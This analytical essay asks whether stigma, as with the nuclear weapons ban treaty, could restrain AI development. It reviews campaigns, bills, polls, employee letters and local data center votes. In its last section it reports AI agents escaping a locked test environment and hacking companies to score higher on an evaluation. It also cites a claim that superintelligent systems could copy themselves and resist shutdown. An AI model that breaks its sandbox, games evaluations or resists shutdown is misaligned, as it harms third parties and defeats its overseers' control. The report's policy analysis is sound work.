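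Even Kazakhstan, which has a security guarantee from Russia, is a doubtful success for the treaty. De Champchesnel (2021), in *The TPNW enters into force*, points out that Kazakhstan has let Russia test missiles at a range on its territory. In a 2019 monitoring report, the charity Norwegian People's Aid judged that this broke the treaty's ban on helping others to develop nuclear weapons. In the next year's report, the charity found no new evidence of such tests and counted Kazakhstan as compliant.

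Mathy found no sign that having a local ICAN partner organisation made a country more likely to ratify. This counts against a theory that depends on domestic pressure, but the measure is crude because it treats a country with one small group the same as one with a mass movement. Many campaigners also work in nuclear-armed and umbrella states because those governments are committed to nuclear weapons.

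### Do the owners feel any stigma?

A stigma works on a state only if the state shares some of the beliefs behind it. Sauer and Reveraert note that the nuclear-weapon states accepted the 2010 NPT statement about the catastrophic consequences of nuclear use. But those states still see their own arsenals as a source of security and prestige.

Adler-Nissen describes three ways of managing a stigma, and Sauer and Reveraert apply them to nuclear weapons. In the first, a state accepts the stigma and changes its behaviour, as Germany did after Nazism. No nuclear-armed state has reacted to the ban treaty in this way. The closest nuclear example is South Africa, which disarmed more than 25 years before the treaty. According to Archbishop Desmond Tutu, President de Klerk called giving up the bomb an essential part of the country's transition "from a pariah state". However, other countries had shunned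 South Africa mainly because of apartheid.

A state can reject the stigma as undeserved. When a far-right party entered Austria's government in 2000, other European countries imposed symbolic sanctions. Austrians replied that they had voted in a free election, and the episode reduced their support for the European Union. The United States, Britain and France rejected the ban treaty on the day it was adopted in 2017, saying they did "not intend to sign, ratify or ever become party to it". That September, NATO, whose members include most of the umbrella states, said the treaty would neither reduce arsenals nor make any country safer.

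A third response is to turn the stigma into a source of pride, as Cuba did with its communism. Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, wrote in 2015 that scrapping Britain's nuclear submarines would make the country "a kind of military capon" (a castrated cockerel). Shaming a government that thinks like this may make it more attached to its weapons.

Sauer and Reveraert add two responses from research on how individuals handle stigma. One is avoidance. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and the European countries that host American bombs refuse to confirm it officially. The other is blaming someone else. India blames China and Pakistan for its arsenal, and Pakistan blames India.

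These responses are weak evidence that the treaty has created a stigma. A government that hides or excuses its weapons may be embarrassed by them, but Israel's secrecy began decades before the treaty and also has strategic uses. Finnemore and Sikkink would take the excuses as a sign that some norm against possession exists. But governments were making the same excuses long before 2017, so the excuses do not show that the treaty has strengthened the norm.

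### Can governments talk their citizens out of the treaty?

A domestic debate helps the treaty only if its supporters can win it. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) used a survey experiment with 1,219 Americans to test government criticisms of the treaty and messages about what other people thought of it. Both kinds of message reduced support. The most effective were government arguments that the treaty would harm security or was a weak institution, each of which lowered support by nearly 20 percentage points.

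The messages did little to change people's existing dislike of nuclear weapons, so Americans can apparently turn against a treaty banning the weapons while still disliking them. Some of the lost support for the treaty might return in a real debate, where campaigners would answer the government. In Sagan and Valentino's later experiment on nuclear use, counter-arguments cancelled most of the effect of other messages.

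The same researchers found much firmer support in Japan, an umbrella state. For *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty* (2020), they surveyed 1,333 people in August 2019. Everyone read a short description of the treaty. One group of 260 then said whether Japan should join: 75 percent said yes, 17.7 percent said no, and the rest were undecided. The other four groups first read an argument against joining:

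- The treaty might undermine American protection.
- It had no effective way to verify disarmament.
- It might damage the NPT.
- Most people who had answered like them opposed it. (The researchers had invented this and told participants so afterwards.)

Support stayed between 72 and 75 percent in every group. With about 260 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a five-point drop, but probably not a 20-point drop. The survey began on the anniversary of the Nagasaki bombing, which may have raised support a little. A poll by the broadcaster NHK that year found 66 percent in favour.

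The researchers concluded that Japan's leaders would not be able to avoid the treaty, but so far the leaders have avoided it. On 24 November 2026 the foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, announced that Japan would not attend the treaty's review conference, even as an observer (Asagiri 2026, *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review*). The government is also considering an emergency exception to Japan's long-standing rule against letting nuclear weapons into the country.

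Public opinion has not changed Japan's policy on the ban treaty, although Japan should be one of the easiest places for it to do so, since the majority for joining is large and hard to sway. One likely reason is that few people vote on the issue. In the 2019 survey, 72 percent of those who identified with the governing Liberal Democratic Party wanted Japan to join the treaty, which their party rejected.

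Domestic pressure changed the Dutch government's behaviour before the treaty existed, but not its view of nuclear deterrence. The peace organisation PAX collected 40,000 signatures, which forced a parliamentary debate in April 2016, and parliament passed several motions in favour of a ban. The government then attended the negotiations but voted against the treaty.

### What allies and nuclear-armed states have done

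Umbrella states can attend the treaty's meetings as observers, which lets them speak and submit papers without accepting the ban. Norway did so in 2022 and 2023, though it stressed in 2023 that it fully supported NATO's nuclear deterrence. It stayed away in 2025 and was absent again when the review conference opened in November 2026, as Teige (2026) reports in *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks*. The foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, attributed the 2025 decision to heightened threats and the need for NATO unity. He says NATO must keep a credible nuclear deterrent as long as Russia has nuclear weapons. Germany also observed the first two meetings and stopped in 2025.

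In 2022, Australia moved slightly closer to the treaty by abstaining on the UN's annual resolution supporting it, after voting against the resolution in previous years. It has not joined. A government gives up little by abstaining or by attending the treaty's meetings, and Norway's record shows how quickly a government can withdraw such gestures when it feels threatened.

The world's total number of warheads has fallen by almost a fifth since 2018, when it was about 15,000, mostly because states dismantled warheads that their armed forces had already retired. But Kristensen and Korda estimate that military stockpiles for potential use grew by about 130 warheads in the year to January 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states continued to modernize their arsenals in 2025.

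ICAN estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent nearly $119 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, 19 percent more than in 2024, according to CP24's *nuclear weapons spending hits record high amid new arms race* (2026). Their spending had grown by 11 percent the year before. The United States spent $69.2 billion in 2025, more than the other eight together, and China spent $13.5 billion, according to Middle East Online's *US leads record rise in spending on nuclear arsenals*.

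Sauer and Reveraert had expected Britain to be the first nuclear-armed state to come under serious pressure. Jeremy Corbyn, who then led the Labour Party, was a lifelong member of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and had said he would never "push the button". But Corbyn lost the 2019 election, and in 2021 the government raised its limit on warheads. By 2025 Britain was spending more on nuclear weapons than Russia.

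The treaty may still have had some effect, because arsenals might have grown even faster without it. But there is no sign that any nuclear-armed state has given up a weapon or cut its nuclear budget because of it.

### Banks and pension funds

The treaty's clearest effect in a country that rejects it is a Belgian bank's decision to stop investing in companies connected to nuclear weapons. KBC, the largest bank in Belgium, made the decision in June 2018 and cited the treaty. Belgium opposes the treaty and hosts American nuclear bombs. The treaty doesn't mention investment, but it forbids members to assist with nuclear weapons, and campaigners argue that financing them counts as assistance.

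Other investors' decisions are harder to credit to the treaty. The largest Dutch pension fund, ABP, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its shares in nuclear weapons companies. Norway's government pension fund had excluded several such companies, including Lockheed Martin, before negotiations on the treaty began. PAX, which tracks these policies, counted eight financial institutions that fully excluded such companies in 2014 and 18 in 2016. Over the same two years, the number on its list of investors that did too little fell only from 411 to 390. Divestment was therefore growing slowly before the treaty, which may have sped it up.

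Divestment is also unlikely to stop anyone from building a warhead. When one fund sells its shares, another investor buys them, and the manufacturers' main customers are governments with growing budgets. Sauer and Reveraert hope instead that divestment will damage the companies' reputations and so weaken their political influence. For that to happen, it would have to become normal for large investors to exclude these companies.

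European rearmament has made this less likely. In 2025 the German asset manager Allianz Global Investors dropped a rule that barred some of its funds from investing in companies that make nuclear weapons within the terms of the NPT. Investors can defend such work as legitimate because the NPT accepts the arsenals these companies supply. One company's decision does not show how widespread the reversal is, but it does show that investors can drop exclusions they have adopted.

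### What critics say

Critics object that the treaty puts pressure on the wrong countries. De Champchesnel, writing for a French military research institute, observes that ICAN has concentrated on NATO members because it thinks they might drop their opposition. Campaigners can lobby the Dutch parliament but can do very little in Moscow or Pyongyang. Sauer and Reveraert accept that debate will probably be livelier in democracies. If stigmatization worked as intended, it might therefore disarm Britain and leave Russia's arsenal untouched.

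The treaty's supporters reply that its rules apply to everyone. In June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the treaty's members held their first meeting in Vienna and condemned "any and all nuclear threats". That November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia and the United States, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The language had evidently spread beyond the treaty's members, though many governments had their own reasons to fear Russia's threats. But the Vienna declaration did not name Russia, and Putin kept making threats. The members' condemnation of all nuclear threats answers the charge that they judge only the West, but not the worry that only democracies will feel the pressure.

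A second objection is that the ban treaty could divide the NPT's members and weaken inspections. The ban treaty does not require countries to accept the stricter inspections that governments developed after finding Iraq's secret programme in the early 1990s. Sweden and Switzerland tried and failed to include that requirement. In *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States*, Müller and Wunderlich (2020) answer that members must at least keep the inspections they already have, so the treaty does not lower the standard. They agree that its inspection rules would be inadequate for a world without nuclear weapons.

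Müller and Wunderlich also argue that the ban treaty will harm the NPT only if its supporters and opponents handle their dispute badly. The evidence since then mostly supports them. The NPT's review conferences failed in 2022 and 2026 because of disputes over Ukraine and Iran, and no country has left the NPT for the ban treaty. The two sides have still moved further apart. Gibbons and Herzog find in *Nuclear Disarmament and Russia's War on Ukraine* that the war gave both sides new arguments. Supporters of the ban could point out that Russia's arsenal had shielded its invasion from outside intervention, while Finland and Sweden responded to the invasion by joining a nuclear alliance.

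The most basic legal objection is that a rule may never bind the nuclear-armed states if all of them reject it. A treaty binds only its members. A rule can also bind other states as customary international law if governments generally follow it and believe that the law requires them to. But a state that objects persistently while such a rule is forming can claim an exemption. NATO governments have protected themselves this way by denying that the treaty contributes to customary law at all.

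Supporters reasonably answer that a treaty can influence states without binding them. Their best example is American restraint on landmines, but the conditions behind that restraint are missing for nuclear arsenals. Unless nuclear-armed states and their allies come to think they can do without the weapons, a treaty that doesn't legally bind them is unlikely to restrain them in practice.

### How long would a fair test take?

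The treaty had been in force for only 13 months when Russia invaded Ukraine, so nobody has seen how it works in calmer times. Sauer and Reveraert themselves thought it unlikely that leaders of nuclear-armed states would change direction in the short term. Earlier norms needed much longer than the treaty has had. The ban on having chemical weapons, for example, came 68 years after the ban on using them.

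Researchers could test the earlier links within about ten years by repeating the American and Japanese experiments, to see whether support for the treaty has grown or become harder to weaken, and by checking whether investors keep their exclusions. Testing for policy change would probably take 20 to 30 years. The test should cover at least one decision on whether to replace nuclear submarines or missiles, which governments make only about once in a generation, and some years of better relations between the great powers.

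Norway and Germany may provide an earlier sign if the threat from Russia recedes. If they return to the treaty's meetings as observers and start to question NATO's reliance on nuclear weapons, the war was probably limiting the treaty's influence. The treaty's supporters will need another explanation for its limited influence if the two countries still stay away.

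## Who is trying to stigmatize AI development, and what do they want forbidden?

Campaigners against AI disagree about what to forbid. Some condemn autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. Others condemn "superintelligence", meaning AI that would outdo people at most mental tasks, or the training of any system more powerful than today's. The most sweeping proposal is to make it shameful to work on AI at all. Campaigners against autonomous weapons mainly want a norm against using them. The rest want norms against development, which are usually harder to enforce.

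### Autonomous weapons

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has come closer than anyone else to using ICAN's method on AI. The coalition wants a treaty against machines that kill without human control. Beatrice Fihn, who directed ICAN when governments adopted the nuclear ban treaty, has since founded Lex International, which also presses for rules on these weapons. Austria and Mexico, which hosted two of the conferences that led to the nuclear treaty, are among the governments pushing for negotiations.

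Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons for 13 years when they met in Geneva for a week in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted them to start negotiating an agreement before the end of the year. On 21 November they promised only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and did not commit to binding rules. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

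The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement", while Fihn called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Fihn's description seems more accurate, because governments have a new date for producing a text, but the states that most want the weapons can still reject it.

They can refuse because the talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. Campaigners against landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons all faced the same obstacle, and each time sympathetic governments moved the negotiations elsewhere. A hundred supportive governments would be enough to move them again. The resulting treaty would probably have a clearer text but lack the signatures of the United States and Russia, which is roughly what happened with nuclear weapons.

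The campaign has an advantage over ICAN because governments protected by American nuclear weapons can apparently support a ban on killer robots without feeling that they are giving up that protection. Belgium, which hosts American nuclear bombs and rejects the nuclear ban treaty, proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons together with Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Activists also say that armies have so far used drones that pick their own targets in only a few places, so there may still be time to act before their use becomes routine.

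Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would not restrict most AI development. A company could still train an AI system of any capability, as long as no military let the system decide whom to kill.

### Superintelligence

The best-known call to forbid superintelligence appeared on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, organised it. The statement asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories. In March 2023, the institute had asked for a six-month halt to AI training. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) notes that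 Silicon Valley did not heed that request.

The signatories are an unusual mix, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who did most to create modern AI, as well as Prince Harry, President Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Fihn. They disagree about what they signed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called building superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Only Moore's version resembles a taboo, since Russell describes a safety rule, and even the statement itself sets out conditions under which building such machines would become acceptable.

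ControlAI, a British campaign group, has turned the demand into a draft law. Its page *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes national bans as a first step towards an international agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, but they can get a subject discussed. The first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber was scheduled for 19 November (Davies 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

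In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a similar bill on 23 September. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that it would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compares the bill's prison terms to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

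The three proposals define superintelligence differently:

| Proposal | What counts as superintelligence | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks | None proposed |
| ControlAI's draft | AI that could seriously damage British security by defeating or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | Life |
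| Sanders and Casar's bill | AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | 20 years |

None of these lines is as easy to see as the one between a nuclear explosion and an ordinary one. A developer might not know that a system could defeat the police until it had built the system. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* therefore also regulates work done long before such a system exists. It would make suppliers of AI computing power keep a register of their customers, and make developers take precautions against improving certain AI skills, such as hacking and manipulating people. It would also forbid research in which AI systems largely design other AI systems without human approval at each stage, with the same penalties as for superintelligence itself. Neither good intentions nor a voluntary safety code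 would be a defence.

Several supporters of the ban compare superintelligence with nuclear weapons, mostly to frighten people rather than to shame anyone. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who also worked on disarmament, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, whereas a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist shutdown. He concludes that no state has an interest in letting anyone build one. This appeal to self-interest would work even on a government that cared nothing for its reputation, provided it believed the danger was real, but many governments plainly don't believe that.

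### Stopping frontier training

Two activist groups, PauseAI and StopAI, make broader demands. PauseAI wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems until developers can show that the systems are safe. StopAI wants to permanently end the pursuit of human-level AI, and its members block doorways in protest.

One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, went to jail in August 2026 for locking the doors of OpenAI's offices during a protest. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) calls Kaufmyn the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest, and Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) gives the sentence as 14 days. That month police also arrested protesters after 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, 2026). The suffragettes used similar tactics,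 but with a much larger movement behind them.

In October 2026, protesters across the United States called for a freeze on rapid AI development. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covered the rally outside OpenAI's headquarters. The slogan recalls the Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s, which also made a simple demand. But that campaign asked the American and Soviet governments to stop together, while an AI freeze in one country would leave foreign developers free to continue.

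Other opponents have turned to the courts. On 12 November, four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the aim as stopping work on systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. A lawsuit can embarrass a company even if it fails, but this one mainly asks a judge to impose restrictions that Congress has not passed.

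### Geoffrey Miller's case for a moral backlash

All these campaigns want a law or a court order. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in May 2023 that a moral backlash could slow AI more than the harshest regulation. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of the mental work people do, tend to treat the technical problems as the main uncertainty and assume that money and talented staff will remain available. Miller thinks a non-violent movement could cut off both the money and the staff.

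He starts with recruitment. AI researchers are used to high pay and admiration, and unlike people who study the genetics of intelligence, they have no experience of being disliked for their work. They could also work in other fields, such as cybersecurity or video games. He expects most of them to leave if their friends and families come to regard the work as evil.

He thinks investors would follow. Many funds already avoid tobacco, gambling and weapons, and could add AI. He expects disgust to spread by association, so a small AI laboratory could lower the share price of the large corporation that owns it until the corporation closed or sold the laboratory. The stigma would then reach anyone who did business with AI companies, including chip makers, cloud providers, banks, lawyers and landlords.

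In Geoffrey Miller's account, laws come after stigma. He argues that the horror of gas in the First World War and the revulsion against human cloning in the 1990s made bans on both fairly easy to pass. He also argues that once people think AGI is evil, they will watch for it and report neighbours and colleagues who work on it. In the earlier model of hidden development, stigma would then raise the chance of detection as well as the penalty. But the Soviet germ weapons programme stayed hidden despite having tens of thousands of staff, which suggests that such detection can't be counted on.

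He expects the backlash to begin with harms people can already see, mainly lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence, rather than with the risk of extinction. One critic replied that such a backlash is likely to hit the wrong target, because an angry public might demand rules on chatbots and deepfakes but leave alone the research that could produce AGI. Another pointed out that if sexual content were enough to get a technology banned, the internet and video games would have been banned long ago.

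A more damaging objection is that AI is too valuable for stigma to stop. Growing cannabis or cloning a person profits a few people, but a slightly better language model is useful to almost every business, so a company has a strong reason to ignore public disapproval. Geoffrey Miller answers that the great benefits of AGI are speculative, and that people who find the technology repugnant will stop believing in them. That may be right about AGI, but it is less convincing about existing products, which customers can judge for themselves. Critics added that AI research is easier to continue in private than nuclear or genetic work because it needs no controlled materials or special laboratories. They also argued that at least one government will want AGI for its own security.

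The proposal also needs an extraordinary amount of stigma, which Geoffrey Miller compares to the disgrace of convicted sex offenders and mass murderers. As precedents he cites behaviour genetics, evolutionary psychology and intelligence research, which he says moral attacks have greatly slowed. But these fields still exist, and they never had AI's investors. Less stigma might be enough. One critic offered nuclear power as a technology that stigma may have slowed, and its growth faltered in many countries although few people think nuclear engineers are wicked. But public fear affected nuclear power largely through regulation and cost, which is closer to the route Miller thought too weak.

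### The technology, the executives or the employees

Talk of evil scientists can also make researchers less willing to listen to a campaign. One sympathetic reader admitted that Geoffrey Miller's title alone had suggested a poorly reasoned argument. This is a serious problem for the campaigns for a ban, because their case depends on researchers' testimony. ICAN could call on survivors of Hiroshima and of nuclear tests, but campaigners against superintelligence have no survivors to call on, so they quote Hinton and Bengio instead. If they taught the public to despise people who know how to build AI, they would discredit these two as well.

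The 2025 statement avoids the problem by condemning a technology, so an engineer or even a chief executive could sign it without admitting wrongdoing. Several signatories made a point of praising AI that cures diseases. But the statement leaves nobody to disgrace. Sobel has called superintelligence "a threat actor in its own right" in an article for PoliticsHome, and if the machine is the threat, its builders can present themselves as protecting everyone else from it.

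Sanders directs his criticism at the people behind AI. According to TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026), the bill's announcement opens with a promise to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. Kaufmyn also aimed his plea to "regain your humanity" at technology leaders. Executives are the fairest target because they make the decisions, and they come closest to the obviously guilty perpetrator that helps a campaign. But by September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI were calling for more government oversight, while President Trump resisted it. Even if Browne is right to suspect that chief executives play down the risk of extinction to avoid regulation, it is harder to shame them for refusing limits when they are publicly asking for some.

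Employees are the most divisive target. Under ControlAI's draft, judges would consider whether an offender held an executive role, but an ordinary engineer could in principle go to prison too. Anyone who takes part in another person's offence would be guilty unless they neither intended nor could reasonably have known what they were contributing to. Yet some employees are helping the campaigns, ABC News reports. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders bill, arguing that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should take the gamble. Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, speaking personally, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Treating these two as criminals would lose a campaign allies inside the companies, but excusing every employee would give up the pressure on recruitment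 that Geoffrey Miller describes.

### Worry and moral condemnation

Many Americans are uneasy about how companies are developing AI. In a national poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its statement, 73 percent supported robust regulation and only 5 percent supported leaving development unregulated, according to Hardin. The institute campaigns for a ban, so its poll deserves more caution than an independent one. But politicians have noticed the unease, and several possible 2028 presidential candidates hurried to publish AI plans in September.

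In the same poll, 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That number seems to include everyone except the 5 percent who supported unregulated development, even people who had no opinion.

People can want AI regulated without thinking its builders are doing wrong. The question about superintelligence also included a safety condition that developers might one day claim to have met. Most of the Italians who called nuclear use "always wrong" likewise gave reasons that depended on its consequences.

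There is much less evidence of moral condemnation. Moore's word "immoral" and Kaufmyn's willingness to go to jail show that some people feel it strongly, but a handful of activists isn't evidence of what the public thinks. Link and Phelan's definition of stigma also requires loss of status. The label "AI oligarchs" attributes bad qualities to people, but Congress and the press still listen to them, and researchers who fear the worst, like Scholz, still work at AI companies.

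Pollsters could measure condemnation more directly by asking whether people would think less of a relative who took a job at an AI company, or whether building superintelligence would still be wrong if scientists agreed it was safe. Researchers could also run an experiment like the one Press and colleagues ran on nuclear strikes, holding the danger constant while raising the promised benefits, and count how many people change their minds.

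## Could stigma restrain AI developers and governments that refuse limits?

The effect of even much stronger moral condemnation of AI would depend on what people condemned. A norm against using dangerous AI would not prevent harm that occurs before anyone outside the company uses it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had not released the models responsible, so a norm against releasing unsafe AI would not have prevented the attack.

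Such a norm could even push companies to keep their strongest systems internal. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that people at both companies are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Only a norm on development would cover dangers that arise in training or from a company's own use of its models.

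A non-use norm may be enough where the danger lies in a particular application. Anthropic, for example, refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk". According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then urged their employers to resist the same pressure, while both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The forbidden uses were clear enough for staff to unite against them. But a government that wants a forbidden use can punish the company that refuses and look for another supplier.

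### Where to draw the line

The most measurable candidate for a development norm is a compute threshold, a cap on the number of computing operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to decide which models need extra precautions, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is hard to hide. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the run takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips working for 100 days. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the site draws about 40 megawatts. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them treat advanced chips as the nearest equivalent to bomb-grade uranium.

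A compute threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the number of calculations needed to reach a given ability halves every year, then after three years an equally capable model could be trained with about 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and people seem unlikely to feel moral horror when someone exceeds a limit that changes every year.

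Another possible line is AI that automates AI research, because each model could then help build a stronger one faster than people can check it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. An auditor inside the company could check the dates, but outsiders could not. A waiting period is also a poor basis for a taboo, because using a model on day 50 instead of day 60 would be unlikely to make a company an outcast.

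Superintelligence is the easiest of these lines to condemn but the hardest to measure. The word has also become less useful to campaigners. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on 29 September President Trump ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. Trump has in effect turned the critics' label into a source of pride. And if the name covers every chatbot, a demand to ban superintelligence sounds like a demand to ban all AI.

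| Line | Is it clear? | Can outsiders see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden application, such as mass surveillance | Fairly | Sometimes |
| A compute threshold | Yes, but it needs regular revision | Often, from chips and power use |
| AI that automates AI research | Partly, since AI already does some of the work | Rarely |
| Superintelligence | No | Perhaps only once it exists |

A nuclear explosion is both the event people dread and the event instruments detect. AI has no equivalent, so a workable norm would probably have to combine a moral objection to superintelligence with a compute threshold that inspectors could enforce. Campaigners would have to persuade people that crossing the threshold was a step towards superintelligence.

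### Employees

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the hacking, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI supported the request in a company statement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

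Asking for tools is a much weaker step than calling the work wrong, and people risked little by signing once their employer had agreed. The companies' actions also had other causes. OpenAI paused some training that month, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced it to.

The companies went further in September. Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Employees probably contributed to this. Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, reports that some insiders wanted to stop training new models entirely. But they feared what the models might do, which is different from being ashamed to build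 them.

Amodei describes one way reputation does affect companies. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this story and gives no example, but it is plausible in an industry that competes hard for a small number of researchers. The effect depends on recruits admiring responsible companies, though. If the public came to despise all AI companies equally, being careful would not help a company recruit.

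### Investors and customers

Investors have shown little sign of disgust. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus also set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, Basu reports, and Anthropic went public that autumn. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so buyers may not have taken the warning literally.

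Investors have not clearly punished restraint either. OpenAI postponed its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", while reportedly seeking at least $30 billion privately. On 30 November Anthropic announced the training delay and a 14-day wait of its own before using a new model to improve the next. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading (Parekh 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives companies a counterexample to the fear that investors will not tolerate a short delay.

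Textron still had other products to sell when it stopped making cluster munitions. Anthropic and OpenAI have no other business, so their owners would lose nearly everything by giving up AI. Google and Meta could in principle close their AI laboratories and survive, as Geoffrey Miller hopes they would, but they would abandon what they regard as the future of their other products.

There is less evidence about customers. Amodei says that they, like recruits, sometimes reward responsible practices. But the Pentagon, one of the most powerful customers a company can have, used its buying power to demand fewer limits.

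### Permission to build data centers

Local voters have obstructed AI companies more than investors have. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local data center measures, 21 of them in Ohio, and chose a restriction or ban in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, which would rule out the 40-megawatt site in the earlier example.

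Some of these votes stopped projects that companies had already proposed, while others were precautionary (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Companies can respond to a local ban by building in the next county, so scattered bans mostly add delay and cost. Statewide pauses would matter more, and the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for one. In an October poll, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban.

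Few of these voters seem to have been thinking about superintelligence. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land and noise as their concerns, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility bills and pollution. A company could meet many of these objections by paying for its own power and using less water, and still train any model it wanted. A vote against a data center is therefore weak evidence of a norm against AI development, even though it restricts development more directly than a petition does.

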